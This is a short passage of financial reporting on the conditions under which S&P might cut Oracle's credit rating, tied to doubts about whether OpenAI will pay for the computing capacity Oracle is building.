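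Trouble at OpenAI could bring a cut sooner than either of the other two conditions. S&P could act once it concluded that OpenAI was unlikely to pay for the capacity Oracle is building, even before OpenAI missed a payment or the loss appeared in Oracle's accounts. As of 4 December, S&P had not changed its rating or outlook.
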